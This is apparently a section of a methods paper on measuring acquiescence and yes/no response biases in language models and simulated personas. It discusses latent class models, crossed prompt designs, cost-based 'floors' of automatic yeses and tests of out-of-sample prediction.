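The two answers differ equally often in both orders, a pattern also found in human surveys. In a 1997 Gallup poll, 50 percent of respondents called Bill Clinton honest when asked about him first, and 57 percent did when asked about Al Gore first. But about 22 percent gave different answers about the two men in each order. Kang cites research that found that the pattern held approximately across 72 data sets. Simple repetition produces exactly the same pattern, so a language model that shows it need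 not be answering as people do.

A departure from the pattern can be more informative. If the model repeated a yes 50 percent of the time but a no only 10 percent of the time, the answers would differ in 29 percent of conversations with the item first and 41 percent with the reversal first. That would be a kind of acquiescence that depends on the conversation. Kang found unequal rates for some questions, but several of those results changed materially when the labels for yes and no changed.

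Temkit's main experiment measured how earlier answers affect later ones. Twelve models judged code, online comments and meals, either in a new conversation or after 5 to 50 earlier questions with mostly yes or mostly no answers. The earlier answers shifted the yes rate by about five points on average, up after mostly yes answers and down after mostly no answers. Five questions had as much effect as fifty, and mostly no answers had about one and a half times the effect of mostly yes answers. A class model fitted to long conversations could therefore misclassify this effect as yea-saying or nay-saying.

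A conversation can also hide a yes tendency, if the model adjusts its second answer to match the first.

### A pool of models

Models are the most natural respondents, because the same model can answer thousands of questions in separate conversations. Some evidence also suggests that differences between models persist when the questions change. In *GYROval*, Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues (2026) gave 20 models scenarios with two defensible options that reflect different cultural values. Changing the topic, the role or the language could move a model's score by more than 20 percent of the scale, but the models' ranking stayed broadly the same.

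Some models behave like strict members of a response-style class. Five of the 56 models Meyer and colleagues tested gave the same number for every item of a 300-item personality test. Most of the five were small, with one to eight billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), but one had 30 billion. Without these five, the correlations between answers to regular and reversed items fell only slightly, to between 0.55 and 0.74, so most of the differences in bias come from models that are somewhat biased but still vary their answers.

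A share of models is harder to interpret than a share of people. Meyer and colleagues studied 46 open models, nearly all those on the Hugging Face website that met certain criteria, such as having 1 to 70 billion parameters. They counted different sizes of the same model separately. If a developer released five more small versions of a model that always agrees, the share of yea-sayers would rise even though no other model had changed.

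Related models also provide less information than their number suggests. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence follows from another. The models shared so many mistakes that a standard formula counted them as about 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 questions, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent. Adding models hardly helps, since Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, got about the same number from 32 models, although the figure rose to between 2.3 and 3.8 when the aim was to reproduce the spread of human answers.

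Models from the same family make the most similar errors. *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of product labelling, found an average correlation between models' errors of 0.53 within families and 0.34 across families. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), when two models were both wrong, they gave the same answer more often if they shared a developer or architecture. More accurate models also had more strongly correlated errors.

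These tasks had correct answers, so the figures don't carry over directly to opinions or response styles. But the formula can show how correlation within model families affects precision. Suppose 56 models come from 14 families of four, and class membership has a correlation of 0.5 within families and none between them. The sample then gives only as much information as 56 / (1 + 3 × 0.5), or about 22, independent models. For an estimated share of 20 percent yea-sayers, the margin of error grows from about 10 to 17 percentage points on either side, even if the researcher knows every model's class with certainty.

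Smaller samples also make significance tests unreliable. Didenko and colleagues cite a common rule that the usual corrections need at least about 50 independent groups. They say that with 11 to 20 models, a test that should give false alarms 5 percent of the time gives them 8 to 12 percent of the time.

### Simulated people

A researcher can get a much larger sample by having one model answer as hundreds of personas, each described in a prompt. If every answer comes from a separate call, a persona's answers have only its description in common. Local independence then holds exactly for each persona, and any classes would be groups of descriptions that get similar answers from the model.

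The class may therefore come from the prompt. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė changed one detail at a time in the profiles of their simulated Lithuanian employees. Changing the job role moved the answers by about half a human standard deviation and changing the education level by a third, while changing gender had almost no effect. The same method could test a yea-sayer class. If a persona stops agreeing with everything when "manager" becomes "clerk", or when the same facts appear in a different order, the class describes how the model responds to the profile.

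Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė also found that simulated employees used a narrower range of the answer scale than real ones. The standard deviation of an individual's answers was 0.79 points for simulated employees and 1.19 for real ones. A model that compresses its answers this way may produce too few personas at the extremes, where yea-sayers and nay-sayers would be.

Inconsistent personas also do not seem to correspond to inconsistent people. *What a One-Hour Interview Does Not Tell an LLM About You* (2026) simulated people from interviews with them and included five pairs of questions that posed the same trade-off in two forms. The real participants took the same position in both forms 33 percent of the time, compared with 48 percent for the simulations based on full interviews. The simulations correctly predicted whether a particular participant would be consistent about as often as expected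 by chance. If this also holds for yes/no questions, a class of yea-saying personas would not identify the real yea-sayers.

### Models that researchers have fitted

The method of Meyer and colleagues is the closest existing approach to a yea-sayer model. It gives each language model a trait and a bias, which can be positive (yea-saying) or negative (nay-saying). Half the difference between the average answers to regular and reversed items measures the trait, and half their sum, minus the midpoint of the scale, measures the bias. For yes rates of 80 and 50 percent, the trait is 15 points above the midpoint, or 65 percent support, and the bias is also 15 points, which is half the net yes tendency. Because the bias varies by degree, the method does not require classifying each model as a yea-sayer or not.

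*Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs* (2026) fits an item response model to personas' ratings on a seven-point scale. The model relates each answer to an unobserved trait and to the properties of the item. The aim is to measure how much personas distort their answers to look good, which is a different response style from yea-saying or nay-saying.

Kriegmair and Wulff (2026), in *Machine individuality*, come closest to separating style, content and chance in the same data. Ten models rated over 100,000 words five times each on qualities such as pleasantness and morality. The analysis divides the variation in the ratings into four parts: the pattern across words that all models share, each model's general lean toward high or low ratings, each model's distinctive ratings of particular words, and chance. The shared pattern accounted for 32 percent of the variation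 and the distinctive ratings for 17 percent on average. Repeating the ratings allowed Kriegmair and Wulff to distinguish a model's distinctive ratings from chance.

None of these models has discrete classes, and only the one with personas treats anything smaller than a whole language model as a respondent.

### A crossed design

To find out whether classes are needed, a researcher could combine the controls from earlier experiments. Every topic would appear with every combination of these features, and each call would start a new conversation:

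| Feature | Versions | What it helps to separate |
|---|---|---|
| Direction | Item and reversal | The model's opinion from its general lean |
| Paraphrase | Five for each direction, some with "not" and some with opposites | A general lean from the effect of one sentence |
| Answer words | Yes/no, and letters with each letter standing for yes in half the calls | A lean toward affirming from a preference for the word "yes" |
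| Order of the options | Both | The meaning of an answer from its position |
| Repetition | Two calls for each version | Chance from everything else |

With 40 topics, this comes to 40 × 2 × 5 × 2 × 2 × 2 calls, or 3,200 per model, when each letter assignment appears with half of the paraphrases. The analysis can build on the shift account of acquiescence. It works with log-odds, the natural logarithm of the ratio of yeses to noes, which are zero when the yes rate is 50 percent:

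Log-odds of yes = ± opinion + lean toward affirming + pull of the word "yes" + effect of this paraphrase

The opinion counts as positive for the item and negative for its reversal. The pull of the word "yes" or "no" is present only when those are the options. The lean is the same for all topics. Each paraphrase has its own effect, and the class model assumes that these effects average zero.

In the example with separate calls, the log-odds are 1.39 for the item (80 percent) and 0 for the reversal (50 percent). Half their difference is the opinion, 0.69, and half their sum is the combined lean, also 0.69. Without the lean, the model would answer yes to the item 67 percent of the time and to the reversal 33 percent of the time. The item-pair formula estimates 80 percent support among content-driven respondents because it uses only the pairs with consistent answers, which are half of the total.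 If replacing the words with letters changed the yes rates to 67 and 33 percent, the whole lean would come from the word "yes". If the rates stayed at 80 and 50 percent, the model would have a tendency to affirm.

Repeating the same call many times is a poor use of the budget. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) reports a demonstration in which models judged whether other models' replies were safe. Using three prompts and three judges instead of one of each cut the projected error by 49 percent, at nine times the cost. Using five prompts, three judges and eight repetitions cut it by only another 5 percent, at 120 times the original cost. Didenko and colleagues cite work by Žatuchin in which increasing the repetitions from one to twenty raised a measure of reliability only from 0.347 to 0.365.

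The feature that should get the most calls depends on the task. In Messing's safety example, prompt wording contributed less than half a percent of the variance, far less than the choice of judge. Experiments on yes/no questions have found much larger wording effects. Messing recommends running a small pilot study to find where the variation is before deciding how to use the rest of the budget.

### Stakes in place of a price

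Economists can raise the price in a survey question, called the bid, and look for yeses that never disappear. Opinion questions have no bid. A language model has no money to spend, but the researcher can attach a cost to the policy: "Should the city close its centre to private cars if this costs each household $50 a year?" The researcher can then raise the cost to $1 million a year, at which a model answering by content would hardly ever say yes. The share of yeses that remains is a floor that probably reflects yea-saying.

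This invented example shows how a floor would distinguish an automatic yes from a general lean. The lean adds 0.3 to the log-odds at every cost, and the automatic process produces a yes in 15 percent of calls whatever the question:

| Yearly cost per household | By content alone | With a general lean | With automatic yeses |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | 83% | 87% | 86% |
| $50 | 50% | 57% | 57% |
| $100 | 12% | 15% | 25% |
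| $200 | 0.2% | 0.3% | 15% |
| $1 million | 0% | 0% | 15% |

At low costs the two explanations are almost impossible to tell apart. At $200 they differ by 15 points.

The reversed question can also be used to look for nay-saying. "Should the city keep its centre open to private cars if closing it would cost each household $1 million a year?" has an obvious answer of yes, so the remaining noes form a second floor. However, a model that overlooks the cost may answer yes to closing the centre and no to keeping it open, which would produce both floors without any response style. Asking the model to state the cost before it answers would help detect this, but might also change the answer.

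Repeated calls can resolve an ambiguity that is hard to avoid with people. If a pool of models has a floor of 15 percent, it may be that 15 percent of the models always say yes, or that every model says yes in 15 percent of its calls. Only the first case would justify a class of yea-sayers. With 100 calls to each model, the researcher could check which case holds.

Existing results suggest that many models would have little or no floor. In Huang's experiment, the yes/no tendency largely disappeared when a model had a firm preference. Temkit's meal questions ranged from grilled salmon with vegetables to deep-fried butter sticks with soda. Across Temkit's three subjects combined, earlier answers affected the ambiguous cases but had no significant effect on the clearly bad ones. Both results fit a lean that strong reasons can outweigh. The five models that gave one answer to every personality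 item might be exceptions.

Absurd stakes may also lead a model to recognise the test or decline to answer. Refusals therefore need their own category, and the stakes should rise in several steps so that the result doesn't depend on one ridiculous question. A floor of yes answers doesn't identify their cause either, since deference could produce one if the user clearly wants the policy. The researcher should therefore leave out any sign of the user's opinion at first, then add one and see whether the floor rises.

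### Predicting answers to new questions

Adding classes may improve a model's fit without improving its predictions. Hess and van Cranenburgh (2025), in *Flexibility without foresight*, tested this on 400 people's choices of transport and 2,147 people's choices between COVID-19 vaccines. Models with three latent classes fitted the data much better than models that left out hidden differences between people. But the simpler models gave a higher average probability to the options chosen by people who were not in the original data.

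Fitting a class model uses each person's whole series of choices. Someone who has driven to work five times is probably in a class that likes driving, which helps to explain the sixth trip. A new person has no earlier choices, so the model can only average over its classes. In the yea-sayer model, this average is the overall yes rate at a given price, which a model without classes can often match.

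The result is somewhat mixed. The average probability of the chosen option rewards overconfident predictions. When Hess and van Cranenburgh compared the predicted and actual popularity of the vaccine options among new people, the simpler models did worst. The class models had their clearest advantage when they used each person's posterior class probabilities to predict further choices by people already in the data.

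For language models, this makes it important to choose what counts as a respondent. If each call is a respondent, a new call is always a new respondent. In the example with separate calls, the item-pair formula would label 40 percent of the pairs as yea-sayers and predict a yes to the next item, but the next call would produce a yes at the usual rate. A language model or a persona can answer again, so knowing its class might help predict its next answer.

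A fair test would hold out some paraphrases, along with every call that used them, when fitting the models. Holding out individual calls at random would make the test too easy, because other calls with the same wording would remain in the data. Didenko and colleagues similarly warn against treating repeated answers to one question as independent evidence. The researcher would compare three statistical models on the held-out paraphrases: one with only opinions and wording effects, one that adds a lean toward yes or no that varies by degree, and one that adds classes instead. A good score is the average log probability a model assigns to the actual answers, which penalises overconfidence.

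Leaving out whole topics is a harder test, but a general habit of agreeing should carry over to the omitted topics. Kriegmair and Wulff ran a comparable check by predicting each model's unusual ratings of words on one quality from its ratings on the other 13. A model's own ratings predicted them 1.7 to 3.4 times as well as other models' ratings did, so the particular views they found carry over to new material. Nobody seems to have run such a test for classes of yea-sayers.

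The classes may also fail because they group habits that don't always occur together. Hancock and Buckell (2025) point out in *A generalised discrete mixture model to better capture preference heterogeneity* that a latent class fixes a whole set of preferences at once. If one class is sensitive to cost and the other to quality, nobody can be sensitive to both. Their alternative allows any combination, and it fitted two sets of data on smoking choices substantially better. The same problem applies to language models, which often lean toward yes on some types of question and no on others. A model that leans toward yes on factual questions and no on moral dilemmas would fit neither a yea-sayer class nor a nay-sayer class.

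Hancock and Buckell also criticise naming classes after their most likely members, since membership is only a probability. Vij and Hess (2026), in *Posterior inference of attitude-behaviour relationships using latent class choice models*, describe a way to check such a name against other evidence. They take the class's average on a measure that was not used to fit the model, weighting each respondent's score by the probability that the respondent belongs to the class. For a supposed yea-sayer class, that measure could be the yes rate on pairs of true and false claims. If the class doesn't say yes to the false claims unusually often, it needs a different name.

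### When classes are justified

Most studies of language models ask a few models many questions, which is the reverse of the situation that latent classes were designed for. Economists infer a person's class because they have only a few answers from that person. With 3,200 answers from one language model, a researcher can measure its lean directly, and there is little left to infer. Classes are more useful with a large number of models or personas and few answers from each. Even then, they are justified only if:

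1. The respondents are models or personas that answer repeatedly, and the researcher does not treat separate calls as different respondents.
2. The yes tendencies form distinct groups, with few respondents between them. A continuous spread calls for a lean that varies by degree.
3. Membership survives new paraphrases, different answer words and, for personas, a rewritten description.
4. Classes predict answers to unseen paraphrases and topics better than a continuous lean does.

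A rate of yes answers that stays above zero even at absurd stakes would strengthen the case, provided that the yeses come from particular respondents and not from all of them occasionally saying yes automatically. Leamer and Lustig found in a human survey that the results were sensitive to the list of classes, which is a reason to report results with and without each class.

If any of these conditions fails, an adjustment for wording is enough. The researcher asks every item in both directions, with several paraphrases and balanced answer options, and takes half the difference between the log-odds of a yes to each wording as the model's opinion. This doesn't work for a model that answers yes to everything, because its answers contain no information about its opinion. Averaging its answers to the two wordings would give 50 percent support, which looks like a moderate view, so the opinion should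 count as missing.
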